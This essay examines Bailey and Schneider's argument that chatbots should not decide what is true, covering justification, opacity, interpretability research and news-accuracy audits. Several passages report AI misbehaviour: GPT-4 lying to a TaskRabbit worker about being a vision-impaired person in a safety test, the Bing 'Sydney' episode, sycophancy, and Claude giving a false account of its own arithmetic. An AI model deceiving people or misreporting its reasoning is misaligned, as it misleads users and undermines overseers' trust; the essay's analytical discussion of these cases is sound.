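# Mark M. Bailey and Susan Schneider on why AI should not decide what is true

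## The 2023 essay and its argument

Mark M. Bailey and Susan Schneider argue in *AI Shouldn't Decide What's True* that nobody should let large language models (LLMs) settle what is true. The essay appeared on 17 May 2023 in Nautilus, an American science magazine. LLMs are AI systems that companies train on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. They underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, and many people now ask a chatbot what they would once have typed into a search engine. The essay is short, and several steps in its argument need explaining before a reader can judge them.

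Bailey chairs the department of cyber intelligence and data science at the National Intelligence University, a US government institution. He previously worked as a data scientist on AI programs in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to Closer to Truth's profile *Mark Bailey*. Schneider is a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University who directs a research centre on the future of the mind and wrote *Artificial You*, a book about AI and consciousness. Their other joint writing is about consciousness. It includes a paper on consciousness and spacetime, which the MPCR Lab announced in *Schneider and Bailey Publish 'Superpsychism' in Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and a white paper for policy-makers to which both contributed, *Is AI Conscious?* by Schneider, Sahner, Kuhn and colleagues (2025). The 2023 essay appears to be their only joint essay on chatbots and truth.

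### What prompted it

In April 2023 Elon Musk told Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, that he would build a rival to ChatGPT called "TruthGPT". He described it as a "maximum truth-seeking AI", according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), which also notes that he had formed a company, X.AI Corp., on 9 March. Musk had helped to found OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson He’ll Launch ChatGPT Rival* quotes him as worried that OpenAI was training its chatbot to be "politically correct, which is simply another way of saying untruthful things". The chatbot Musk's company later released is called Grok.

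According to Bailey and Schneider, Carlson then proposed TruthGPT as the search engine of the Republican party. The reports in Fortune and TheWrap do not mention this proposal. The closest remark in TheWrap is Carlson's comment that the world seems to need "a third option" besides Google and OpenAI with Microsoft.

Carlson stated a fear close to one of Bailey and Schneider's. Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* quotes him warning that AI "could be programmed to lie to us for political effect". So both sides thought that whoever trains a chatbot can slant it, but they disagreed about the remedy. Musk wanted a chatbot without the slant, while Bailey and Schneider did not want people to treat any chatbot as the arbiter of truth, a source whose answer settles a question so that people stop checking.

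Other specialists had narrower doubts about Musk's plan. Zahn (2023), in *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'*, collected several for ABC News. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, suspected that by "truth" Musk meant "agrees with me". Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said that making a chatbot fair or neutral depends partly on its designers' judgement. Both remarks are about who decides what counts as true or neutral, and a reader could accept them and still hope for a better designer.

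The other prompt was a Senate hearing on 16 May, the day before the essay came out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, testified that chatbots would produce persuasive lies on an unprecedented scale. Bailey and Schneider quote both men and present their own subject, truth, as a further concern that people should examine alongside the more concrete dangers.

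### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

Training begins with billions of lines of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives the model one stretch at a time. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software compares this prediction with the token that actually followed, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output) so that this token would have received a higher probability. Training lowers the average of the penalty −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the actual token at position t. The penalty is near zero when the model gave that token a probability close to 1, and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

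After enough repetitions, a model given the words "The capital of Canada is" will put most of its probability on "Ottawa", because that is how such sentences usually continue. If most of the training text had named Toronto, the same procedure would have made the model favour Toronto. Companies then train the model further on answers that people have written or rated, which makes it usable as a chatbot. The finished system composes a reply one token at a time, choosing each one based on the question and the reply so far.

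This explains why chatbots hallucinate, that is, present false or invented statements as fact. A fluent continuation is often true, but not always. Marcus told the senators about a chatbot that accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Even a link to a real page does not guarantee that a claim is true. The commentary *New sources of inaccuracy?* describes how, in February 2025, Google's AI Overview, a generated answer at the top of search results, cited as fact an April Fool's satire about microscopic bees powering computers. A user who followed that link could at least have discovered that the article was satire.

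Opacity, also called the black box problem, means that even experts have difficulty saying how a model's internal numbers led to a given answer. An engineer with full access can print out every parameter and still not see why the model named one city and not another, because the answer depends on billions of numbers acting together. Companies' secrecy about their training text is a separate obstacle. Marcus raised both at the hearing, telling the senators that outsiders did not know what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, then its newest model, and that even the makers of such systems do not entirely understand how they work. Disclosing the training text would end the secrecy but not the opacity, which Bailey and Schneider put "at the root of the problem".

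The philosophical part of the essay is an old account of knowledge as justified true belief, on which a person knows something when she believes it, it is true, and she has justification for it, meaning whatever makes a belief well grounded and not merely a lucky guess. If someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, and she believes an answer that happens to be correct, she has a true belief, but whether she has knowledge depends on the grounds the reply gives her. Bailey and Schneider credit the account to Plato, though their argument does not depend on this. The attribution is common but a little loose, because in the *Theaetetus* Socrates examines the idea that knowledge is true judgement with an account, and the dialogue ends without accepting it.

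### The steps of the argument

Bailey and Schneider begin by contrasting a search engine, which returns a list of websites for the user to weigh, with a chatbot, which returns a few paragraphs without explaining where the information came from. The chatbot may also suggest what to ask next, which steers the user's inquiry. The two expect the habit of relying on such answers to weaken individual decision-making and to push the world's questions toward "a mediocre realm of groupthink". Their point about missing sources was already only partly true in 2023, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot attached links to its answers. The rest of their argument holds even with links, because the sources have been chosen and the conclusion written before the user sees any of them.

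Bailey and Schneider's next premise, about knowledge, is that solid justification requires a transparent process for arriving at the belief, and they call chatbots "the antithesis of transparency". They give no argument for the transparency requirement, though much of their case depends on it and philosophers disagree about whether justification requires anything of the kind. In *on Grok, other LLMs, and epistemology*, the social scientist Spencer Greenhalgh gives Wikipedia as an example of a transparent process. Greenhalgh concedes that the encyclopedia gets things wrong but points out that anyone can read an article's edit history and the editors' disputes over it. A chatbot's reply comes with no such record.

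Bailey and Schneider next raise the problem of bias in the training text. A model's predictions reflect its training data, so biased data produce biased answers, even when no one means harm. Their example is a programmer who sincerely but wrongly believes that the training text represents the truth. Marcus had made much the same point to the senators, with more emphasis on power: "Those who choose the data will make the rules."

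An authoritarian regime or an irresponsible company could also deliberately build a model that holds to an ideological line or spreads disinformation. Bailey and Schneider add that anyone with access to the system, not only a dictator or a chief executive, could in principle tamper with the data or the model. Opacity makes this worse, because a slant that nobody can read from the model's parameters is hard to find and easy to deny. They leave that connection mostly implicit, but it ties the political half of the essay to the philosophical half.

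Bailey and Schneider also argue that chatbots do not reliably share human values and are hard to predict, which they call the alignment problem. They cite two episodes as evidence that some chatbots have already behaved erratically and deceived people.

Bailey and Schneider end their argument by looking ahead to an internet full of AI systems built by rival companies and rival states, each "claiming a monopoly on 'truth'". They now worry about fragmentation, with politics split into "bubbles of self-reinforcing ideology", whereas earlier they worried about groupthink, with everyone's questions leading to the same dull answers. Both could happen at once if the users of each chatbot grew more alike while the groups drifted apart. But the two outcomes call for different evidence, and a reader who feared only groupthink might welcome thousands of competing chatbots.

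### Sydney and the TaskRabbit worker

Bailey and Schneider write that "ChatGPT 3.5 developed an alter-ego, Sydney", which seemed to have psychological breakdowns and confessed to wanting to hack computers and spread misinformation. But Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for its Bing chatbot, a different product from OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5. Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023 and said in March that it had been running on a version of GPT-4.

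The "confession" also looks milder in context. It comes from a long conversation that Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, published that February. Roose had asked the chatbot to imagine its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality, and to describe what such a self would want. A system that continues text fittingly will tend to answer that request with dark wishes. Other parts of the conversation are harder to attribute to the prompt, such as the chatbot's repeated declarations of love for Roose after he had tried to change the subject. The episode therefore shows that a major company released a chatbot whose behaviour it had not foreseen, but it is poor evidence that the chatbot had a plan.

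The second story concerns a safety test of GPT-4. In Bailey and Schneider's account, the model had internet access, met a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors), and hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to be a person with a vision impairment. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 includes this exchange, with both the false statement and the model's written reasoning that it should not reveal what it was.

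GPT-4 had considerable human help in this test, which an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, ran on early versions of the model. By the group's own account, the model could not operate a web browser, so a researcher carried out its steps on the website, and humans suggested using TaskRabbit. The model wrote out its reasoning because the testers had prompted it to reason out loud. OpenAI's report adds that the versions tested were ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources without help. Bailey and Schneider conclude that GPT-4 behaved as an agent and used deception to achieve its goal. The model did use deception, but much of the agency they attribute to it came from the testers.

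The essay is about people asking a factual question and getting a wrong answer, which happens in neither episode. The law professor's case from the previous day's hearing would have been a better example. The two stories can support a more general distrust, because a system that will produce a convenient falsehood in one setting gives its users some reason to check it in others.

### Chatbots that err, and chatbots that decide

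Bailey and Schneider spend most of the essay on how chatbots go wrong, and that part of their case would weaken as chatbots became more accurate. They also make a stronger claim, that even a good chatbot should not decide what is true. They raise it early, when they describe the slide into groupthink and then remark that this assumes "a wholly neutral AI model" and is really the "best-case scenario". They return to it near the end, writing, "Humans will all lose if we place AI in front of our own discernment".

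The stronger claim is a defence of epistemic autonomy, a person's ability to form beliefs by weighing reasons and evidence for themselves. Bailey and Schneider never use the phrase, but they express recognisably the same idea when they write of websites "from which to evaluate the information yourself", the opportunity "to generate your own conclusion", "individual decision-making" and "our own discernment".

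Examples of hallucination and deceit cannot establish this claim, because it is supposed to hold for a chatbot that has neither fault. Accuracy may even strengthen the worry. Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the senators that users were fairly sophisticated about checking answers, but he feared that as models improved people would apply "less and less of their own discriminating thought process". He thereby conceded much of what Bailey and Schneider needed to show, but he gave no data and said in the same answer that users are more capable than people often assume.

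The stronger claim also needs a limit that the essay doesn't state. Bailey and Schneider accept AI that recognises faces on smartphones and detects credit card fraud. Yet in both cases people let software decide whether something is true, namely that a face belongs to the phone's owner or that a thief made a purchase. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, mentioned that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, already tests face recognition systems and publishes how accurate they are. Such tests count right and wrong answers, and nobody has to explain the parameters. Perhaps chatbots are different because a phone owner notices at once when the phone refuses to unlock, while someone who asks a chatbot about history or politics may never find out that the answer was wrong. Or perhaps contested questions require judgement in a way that matching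 a face does not. Bailey and Schneider could give either reply, but the two would rule out different uses of a chatbot.

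## Whether an unexplained answer can justify a belief

Set out in steps, the philosophical core of Bailey and Schneider's essay runs as follows.

1. A person knows something only if she has justification for believing it.
2. She has justification only if the process that led to the belief is transparent.
3. The process by which a chatbot arrives at an answer is not transparent.
4. So someone who believes a thing only because a chatbot's answer states it does not know it.
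5. So a chatbot should not decide what is true.

The first three steps entail the fourth, but the fourth does not entail the fifth without a premise that Bailey and Schneider leave unstated, that nothing should settle a question for people unless its answers can give them knowledge. This is plausible for an encyclopedia but less so elsewhere. A tennis umpire's call, for example, settles whether the ball was in, even when nobody on the court knows. The premise also gives only a necessary condition for settling questions, so a source that meets it is not thereby entitled to settle them. If a critic refuted the transparency requirement, that would show that people can learn from chatbots, but Bailey and Schneider could still object, on grounds of epistemic autonomy, to letting chatbots settle questions for people.

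Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that knowledge needs justification. Most of the disagreement is about the transparency requirement, which some philosophers reject outright and others say would also rule out trusting people. The argument also claims that chatbots are opaque, which researchers who study the insides of models are trying to change. The word "only" in the fourth step matters because an answer may come with support that the reader can check for herself.

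### Reliability and access

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that it mostly yields true beliefs. Someone who sees an espresso cup in her hand knows it is there, although she probably cannot explain how her visual system works. Access internalists disagree. They hold that only things the believer is aware of can justify her belief, so a reliable process she is unaware of cannot justify it.

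The transparency requirement is incompatible with reliabilism and stronger than access internalism requires. Suppose someone has checked a chatbot's answers to two hundred questions about the dates of treaties and found them all correct. She is aware of that record, and it is a reason to believe the next date, even though she can't learn from it how the chatbot works. An access internalist can accept this reason, but Bailey and Schneider apparently cannot, because they ask for a transparent process.

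Reliabilism also has difficulty specifying what exactly should be reliable. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that a single percentage of true answers would make no sense for chatbots, because the rate varies with the product, the topic and the phrasing of the question. A hypothetical chatbot might get 98 percent of everyday questions right and 60 percent of questions about obscure court cases. If nine in ten questions are everyday ones, its overall score is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60, or about 94 percent. A lawyer who relied on that figure when asking about an obscure case would be badly misled. Separate scores for each kind of question would help her if somebody had measured them and she could tell which kind hers was.

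### Schneider's case that chatbots fail both tests

Two years later, Schneider published *Chatbot Epistemology* (*Social Epistemology*, 2025) without Bailey. She argues that chatbots satisfy neither theory, mainly discussing the large companies' models as of August 2024.

Schneider's reliabilist argument is the weaker of her two. She calls hallucination and the black box problem "major failures in system reliability", but only hallucination is a failure of reliability. A reliabilist who accepts that people can't explain their own eyesight has no reason to object to chatbots merely because people can't explain them. The black box problem matters to a reliabilist only indirectly, because it makes errors harder to predict. How often chatbots err has to be measured, and Schneider's article gives no error rate for factual questions.

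For access internalism she sets four conditions, which she credits to a suggestion by the philosopher Steven Gubka. When someone uses a chatbot, she must be able to tell the following, or be confident in knowledgeable experts who can:

- how the system generated the output;
- where the "reasons" it used came from;
- that nobody has tampered with the system;
- how to trace what went wrong when an answer is incorrect.

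In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step fetches documents that seem relevant to the question, and the model uses them to write its answer. Schneider thinks this reduces hallucinations at least slightly but leaves the model as opaque as before. She also asks what makes a document relevant. The criterion could be shared words, popularity with earlier users or fit with the context, but any criterion needs a justification, which needs another in turn. She takes this old regress problem from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm and grants that it may set too demanding a general standard. She still worries about scale, because everyone who uses a popular chatbot depends on one criterion that most of them have never heard of.

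That worry is fair, but it applies equally to search engines, which also rank pages by a criterion their users cannot see. Schneider notes that Google handled about 92 percent of the world's searches. So a hidden criterion for relevance does not distinguish chatbots from the search engines that the 2023 essay preferred.

Citations do not satisfy Schneider either. She writes that the links from the GPT-4-era chatbot she examined often have little to do with the text, and that the model "just adds the citations after the fact". This cannot be true of every system, because some search before they answer, and the pages they fetch influence the answer. Even a link added afterwards can help. If a reader opens the page and finds the claim well supported there, the reader's belief now rests on the page. The chatbot helped find that page, but its opacity no longer matters to the belief.

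One could object that users can rely on experts who vouch for the chatbot, just as patients believe doctors and students believe textbooks. Philosophers count such testimony (learning from what others tell us) as a normal source of knowledge. Schneider answers that the chatbot is a black box to the company's own engineers too, and that they may feel pressure to keep quiet about defects. Outside experts usually cannot examine a closed model at all.

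Her answer is strong when the experts are supposed to explain the model's reasoning, but weaker when they vouch for its results. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials show that it works, though nobody fully understands how. Outsiders can test a closed chatbot in much the same way, by asking it questions and marking the answers.

Schneider questions this kind of track record with her "challenge of diachronic justification". What testers establish about one version of a system does not carry over to later versions without further study. An update changes the parameters, and so changes the system, even if the product keeps its name. New training data may include falsehoods that other chatbots, or people trying to poison the data, have put on the web. Users may never learn that anything has changed. Magnus similarly notes that when a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong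 answer, it may have improved generally, or engineers may have patched only that answer.

Taken strictly, the challenge would invalidate every earlier test after even the smallest adjustment, which seems too strong. Testers can also run the same questions again on each new version, and her own wording allows for that. If an untested update is in fact as reliable as the old version, a reliabilist will say that users' beliefs are still justified, even though no one has current evidence that they are. But for access internalists that evidence was the whole justification, so they have to take the challenge more seriously.

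### How a model added 36 and 59

Whether chatbots are opaque depends partly on the state of research, and researchers have made some progress in explaining them. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, its smallest model at the time. The researchers used a method called circuit tracing. They built a replacement model that imitates the original but has parts that are easier to interpret, such as one that becomes active for numbers ending in 6. Then they traced which active parts influenced which others as the model produced an answer.

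In one test, the researchers had the model add 36 and 59, and found that it used two parallel paths. One path estimated the total at roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together these are enough to give the answer if the estimate is off by less than five, because the total must then lie between 88 and 96, and the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

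When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: 6 + 9 is 15, carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. This was a false account of what had happened inside the model, but an unsurprising one, because the training text contains many explanations of that kind.

Schneider takes the episode as evidence that even experts can barely follow a model's reasoning, and it is hard to dismiss as evidence about chatbots' explanations of themselves. But the false explanation still shows that 36 + 59 = 95, and anyone who works through it knows the answer, whatever the model did. An explanation can misdescribe how a model reached its answer and still justify that answer, so long as the reader can check each step. When a chatbot reports that it has weighed the medical evidence and found that most of it favours one drug, however, most readers can't check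 that weighing. If it never took place, the report gives them no reason to believe the conclusion.

Circuit tracing has not made answers transparent in general. Joshua Batson, who led the research, wrote in 2025 that the method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for prompts of only tens of words. Two of the leading teams have since lowered their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith, Neel Nanda and others at Google DeepMind announced that they were moving away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" toward more immediately useful problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully explaining a network's mechanisms to safety research likely to be useful within about 6 to 18 months.

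One of Lindsey's reasons is that as models improve, they do more of their reasoning internally, so users can learn less from the reasoning they write out. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers can now sometimes find out why a model did a particular thing, which they could rarely do in 2023. They still can't do this for the ordinary questions people type into chatbots, so the premise that chatbots are opaque holds at the end of 2026.

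### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as the reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have had an effect when the experimenters asked. The shoppers said they had chosen based on quality, much as Claude said it had carried the 1 when it explained its sum.

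The philosopher Uwe Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, uses this kind of human opacity to reply to Inkeri Koskinen, who holds that scientists cannot rationally trust results from AI tools whose workings nobody can explain. Peters argues that by that standard no scientist could be trusted either, since scientists cannot be sure what caused their own judgements. He describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She cites the plaques she saw, her training on thousands of scans, and the high accuracy of her past classifications. These are good reasons to believe her, even though they don't reveal what went on in her brain.

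If Peters is right, the transparency requirement is false as Bailey and Schneider state it. Schneider's four conditions are also doubtful, because a reader of a printed encyclopedia can rarely say how an entry's writer arrived at a date. Peters does not conclude that reliability is enough. He wants developers to validate and monitor their systems, and to test explanations, for instance by masking the features that supposedly drove a classification and checking whether performance drops. But he is writing about scientific tools that sort images or data into categories, and a chatbot that will discuss anything is much harder to test this way.

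People and chatbots also differ in a way that Peters's argument doesn't cover. People have a lifetime's practice in judging other people, and Magnus argues that several of their usual methods don't work on chatbots. Fluent use of a field's vocabulary is some evidence of a human writer's competence, because people usually learn the two together, but a chatbot can produce the vocabulary with or without the competence. Another method is to test a source on what one already knows and, if it does well, trust it a little further. Magnus tried this on ChatGPT with a topic from the philosophy of science. It gave quite good answers about "inductive risk", but then credited the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis.

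Checking a chatbot's answer with a second chatbot may not help much, because both may have learned the same mistakes from the same text. Suppose each answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81 percent of cases and both are wrong in 1 percent, so when they agree they are right 81 times out of 82, or nearly 99 percent of the time. If they make the same mistakes, they always agree and are right 90 percent of the time, the same as either one alone.

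Magnus also says that a chatbot could never be an authority because it models discourse, not the world. That claim looks too strong now that AI systems prove major theorems, and his examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, which could not look anything up. His point about calibration holds up better, because although newer models make fewer mistakes, readers still can't easily tell where a chatbot's competence on a subject ends.

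### Calculators, timetables and testimony

Magnus leaves open whether people can ever be justified in believing a chatbot, and asks for a clear explanation of how they could be. Fintan Mallory had offered part of one in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023). On most theories of meaning, words mean something because a speaker intends them to or follows a convention in using them, and a chatbot does neither. Mallory accepts that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless, and proposes that users treat them as speech in a game of make-believe. The chatbot need not intend to tell anyone that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso, just as a child's doll need not intend to represent a baby.

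People can learn facts in such a game of make-believe. Mallory compares chatbots to a pocket calculator, which understands nothing about numbers but reliably displays the right numeral. Players of a Ouija board engage in much the same make-believe but learn nothing about the world, because nothing ties the letters to the facts. On his account, then, a chatbot's lack of intentions does not prevent people from gaining knowledge from it. That depends on how well its outputs match the facts, which he says has to be settled system by system. However, a calculator's engineers understand its circuits even though its user doesn't. The example therefore shows that justification does not require the user to understand how the device works, but leaves open whether anyone has to.

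Orestis Palermos questions the assumption that a machine without intentions cannot testify. In the abstract of *Knowledge from AI*, which the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective (SERRC) posted in November 2025, he draws on John Greco's idea of massively shared agency, in which participants in a large joint undertaking need not all have its overall aim in mind. A railway timetable may be an example. Many people and a lot of software produce it, and possibly nobody intends each line, but passengers still learn from it when the train leaves. If chatbots belong to undertakings like that, their answers might count as testimony. Palermos also asks who bears responsibility for those answers.

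Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, prefers to keep the definition of testimony unchanged and suggests reasoning about an AI system *as if* it were a human testifier wherever the likeness is relevant. The choice among these accounts matters less to Bailey and Schneider's argument than it may seem. If an AI's answer counted as testimony, the listener would not have to inspect the speaker's mind, just as she does not with people, but she would still need a speaker who is usually right.

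### When a computer can check the answer

The clearest counterexample to the transparency requirement comes from mathematics. A problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, asks for every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. Every even number works. For example, when α = 2, the sum is 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1), which is a multiple of n. The number 1 fails at n = 2, because 1 + 2 = 3 is odd. There are infinitely many values to try, so showing that only even numbers work requires a proof. AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, found one and solved two other problems from the same contest.

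Nobody had to understand how AlphaProof came up with the idea. It wrote its proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. People still have to make sure that the theorem's statement matches the original problem, since Lean will also verify a proof of the wrong theorem, but they can do that without looking inside the model.

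Bailey and Schneider could reply that this process is transparent, because Lean's rules are public and anyone can run the check. That is reasonable, but it narrows their argument. If transparency applies to the grounds for a belief and not to how someone found them, then a chatbot's opacity is no obstacle when it can give grounds that people or reliable programs can check. The argument then covers only answers that the chatbot can't support in this way.

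Quite a few everyday answers come close to the mathematical case. A programmer can run the code that a chatbot writes, and a student can look up a quotation in its supposed source. The case of Peters's neuroradiologist is less close, since nobody can prove a diagnosis from a scan, though later examinations can show how often she was right. No program can check an answer about whether a war was justified or which party's policy is fairer, and no later event will settle it to the satisfaction of all sides. A chatbot therefore cannot establish a track record on such questions.

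Many questions mix the two kinds. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a minimum wage reduces employment, and it answers yes, citing three real studies and describing them accurately. If it left out ten good studies that found the opposite, a reader could open every link, find no error, and still misjudge the evidence.

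## Effects on individual judgement and diversity of opinion

A chatbot that leaves out ten studies can lead a reader to misjudge the evidence. If millions of people ask the same question and get the same selection of studies, most of them will make the same mistake, and few will be able to correct it. Bailey and Schneider fear this kind of groupthink, and they expect it even from a model whose answers nobody has slanted.

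Bailey and Schneider claim both that people's judgement weakens and that their opinions become more alike, but either could be true without the other. Someone with excellent judgement may copy a chatbot's answers because she is busy, which makes opinions more uniform but leaves her judgement intact. People could also lose the habit of weighing evidence and still disagree, if each used a chatbot that agreed with its user.

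### How a neutral chatbot could narrow opinion

Suppose two neighbours want to know whether their town should add fluoride to its water. A search engine gives them pages from a health agency, a dentists' association and a campaign against fluoride, and a newspaper report on a new study. One neighbour reads the first two and the other reads the last two, so they arrive at the town meeting with different facts and different worries. A chatbot gives both of them the same three paragraphs, mostly about tooth decay, with half a sentence on whether a council may medicate people without their consent. It then suggests asking what concentration is safe. Both neighbours follow the suggestion, and neither considers the question of consent. This can happen even if every statement in the answer is true and nobody at the chatbot's company intended it.

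Bailey and Schneider give no data on how often suggested questions steer people. Google also suggests further questions, and it shows much the same first page to people who type the same words. But an AI's single written answer can hide disagreements between sources that a page of search results can show.

Switching between chatbots may not restore much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

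Chatbots don't give everyone the same answer, though. Schneider describes an Anthropic study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to match its user's beliefs at the expense of truth. The researchers asked five models to comment on arguments, poems and mathematics, and the comments shifted when users said what they thought of the text. If the neighbours reveal their views on fluoride when they ask, they may well get different answers. Their opinions would then be less uniform, but their judgement wouldn't improve, because each would mostly hear her own opinion repeated.

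### 101 people and one chatbot

Uniformity has a cost because a group can be right more often than its members. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose 101 people settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote, each judging independently and each right 60% of the time. The majority is right when at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is

Σ (k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98,

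where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. It works because independent errors largely cancel out.

Now suppose all 101 repeat the answer of one chatbot that is right 90% of the time. Each person does much better than before, so it was reasonable for each of them to switch. But the group's error rate rises from about 2% to 10%, because 101 copies of an answer contain no more information than one.

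The majority becomes less reliable even if only some people copy the chatbot. If 20 people copy it and the other 81 judge for themselves, the majority is right about 93% of the time. With 30 copying, the figure is about 90%, hardly better than if everyone had copied. Those 30 vote as a block, so when the chatbot is wrong, 51 of the remaining 71 must be right to outvote them, and on average only about 43 are.

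The example is highly idealised. Real people read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so their errors were never independent. The example also assumes that each person is right more than half the time. If each were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 2% of the time, and copying the chatbot would be far better. Most questions aren't yes-or-no, and often nobody counts votes. Finally, if the chatbot were right 99% of the time, copying it would beat the independent majority, and this argument against relying on it would fail.

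Losing dissent makes a group's mistakes harder to correct. When a majority of independent judges is wrong, the majority is usually narrow, so nearly half the group has the right answer and might persuade the rest. If everyone has copied the same wrong answer, nobody in the group has a reason to check it again.

### What people do with an answer and its sources

Bailey and Schneider contrast the chatbot user with someone who opens websites and weighs them. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, from July 2025, examines how often people open and weigh websites. The researchers used browsing records from 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. The records covered 68,879 Google searches in March 2025, about 18% of which produced an AI summary above the results.

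| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked on a link in the summary | 1% of visits | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of pages | 16% of pages |

This is what Bailey and Schneider would predict, but the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Google produced summaries for 53% of searches with ten or more words and 8% of searches with one or two words. People who type a single word are often looking for a particular website, so they would click more anyway. The researchers also had to run the searches again in April to see which ones produced summaries, and some pages may have changed in the meantime.

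The 15% click rate without a summary fits the essay's argument less well, because it means the careful comparison of websites that chatbots supposedly threaten was not very common to begin with. The summaries also did not draw on a noticeably narrower set of popular sites. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of the links in summaries and 17% of those in ordinary results.

Of the summaries, 88% cited at least three sources, so few fit the essay's complaint about missing sources. But a citation is useful only if the source supports the claim, and *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a large test of this. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the test with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. They put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June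 2025, and journalists rated 2,709 answers.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. They included claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no source. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the assistant presented a satirical radio segment as fact and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants were each below 25%.

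The broadcasters have an interest in the findings, because they compete with chatbots for audiences and want regulators to act. They also told the chatbots to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. Chatbots were also improving. In the BBC's own two rounds of testing, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% within months. The 45% figure is probably too high for the chatbots of late 2026. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports on audits in which chatbots could get the facts right but still fail on context and judgement. These failures are harder for users to catch, because checking the individual facts won't expose them.

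The chatbots' performance in the EBU test also depended heavily on the question. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 40% of answers about whether Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was a dictator. Relying on a chatbot for the first question is fairly harmless, but the chatbots did much worse on the second, where people most need to weigh several views.

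Users seem to rarely check AI answers. In a separate BBC survey, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, notes that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. This does not contradict the 1% figure, because it is self-reported and concerns a different product from the one Pew tracked.

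Still, most people do not use chatbots for news, whereas the groupthink prediction assumes that chatbots are everywhere. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used them for news, up from 7% the year before. In Britain, one person in five uses AI to access news, but the BBC still dominates, according to a survey by the regulator Ofcom reported in Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026).

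### Better ideas that resemble each other

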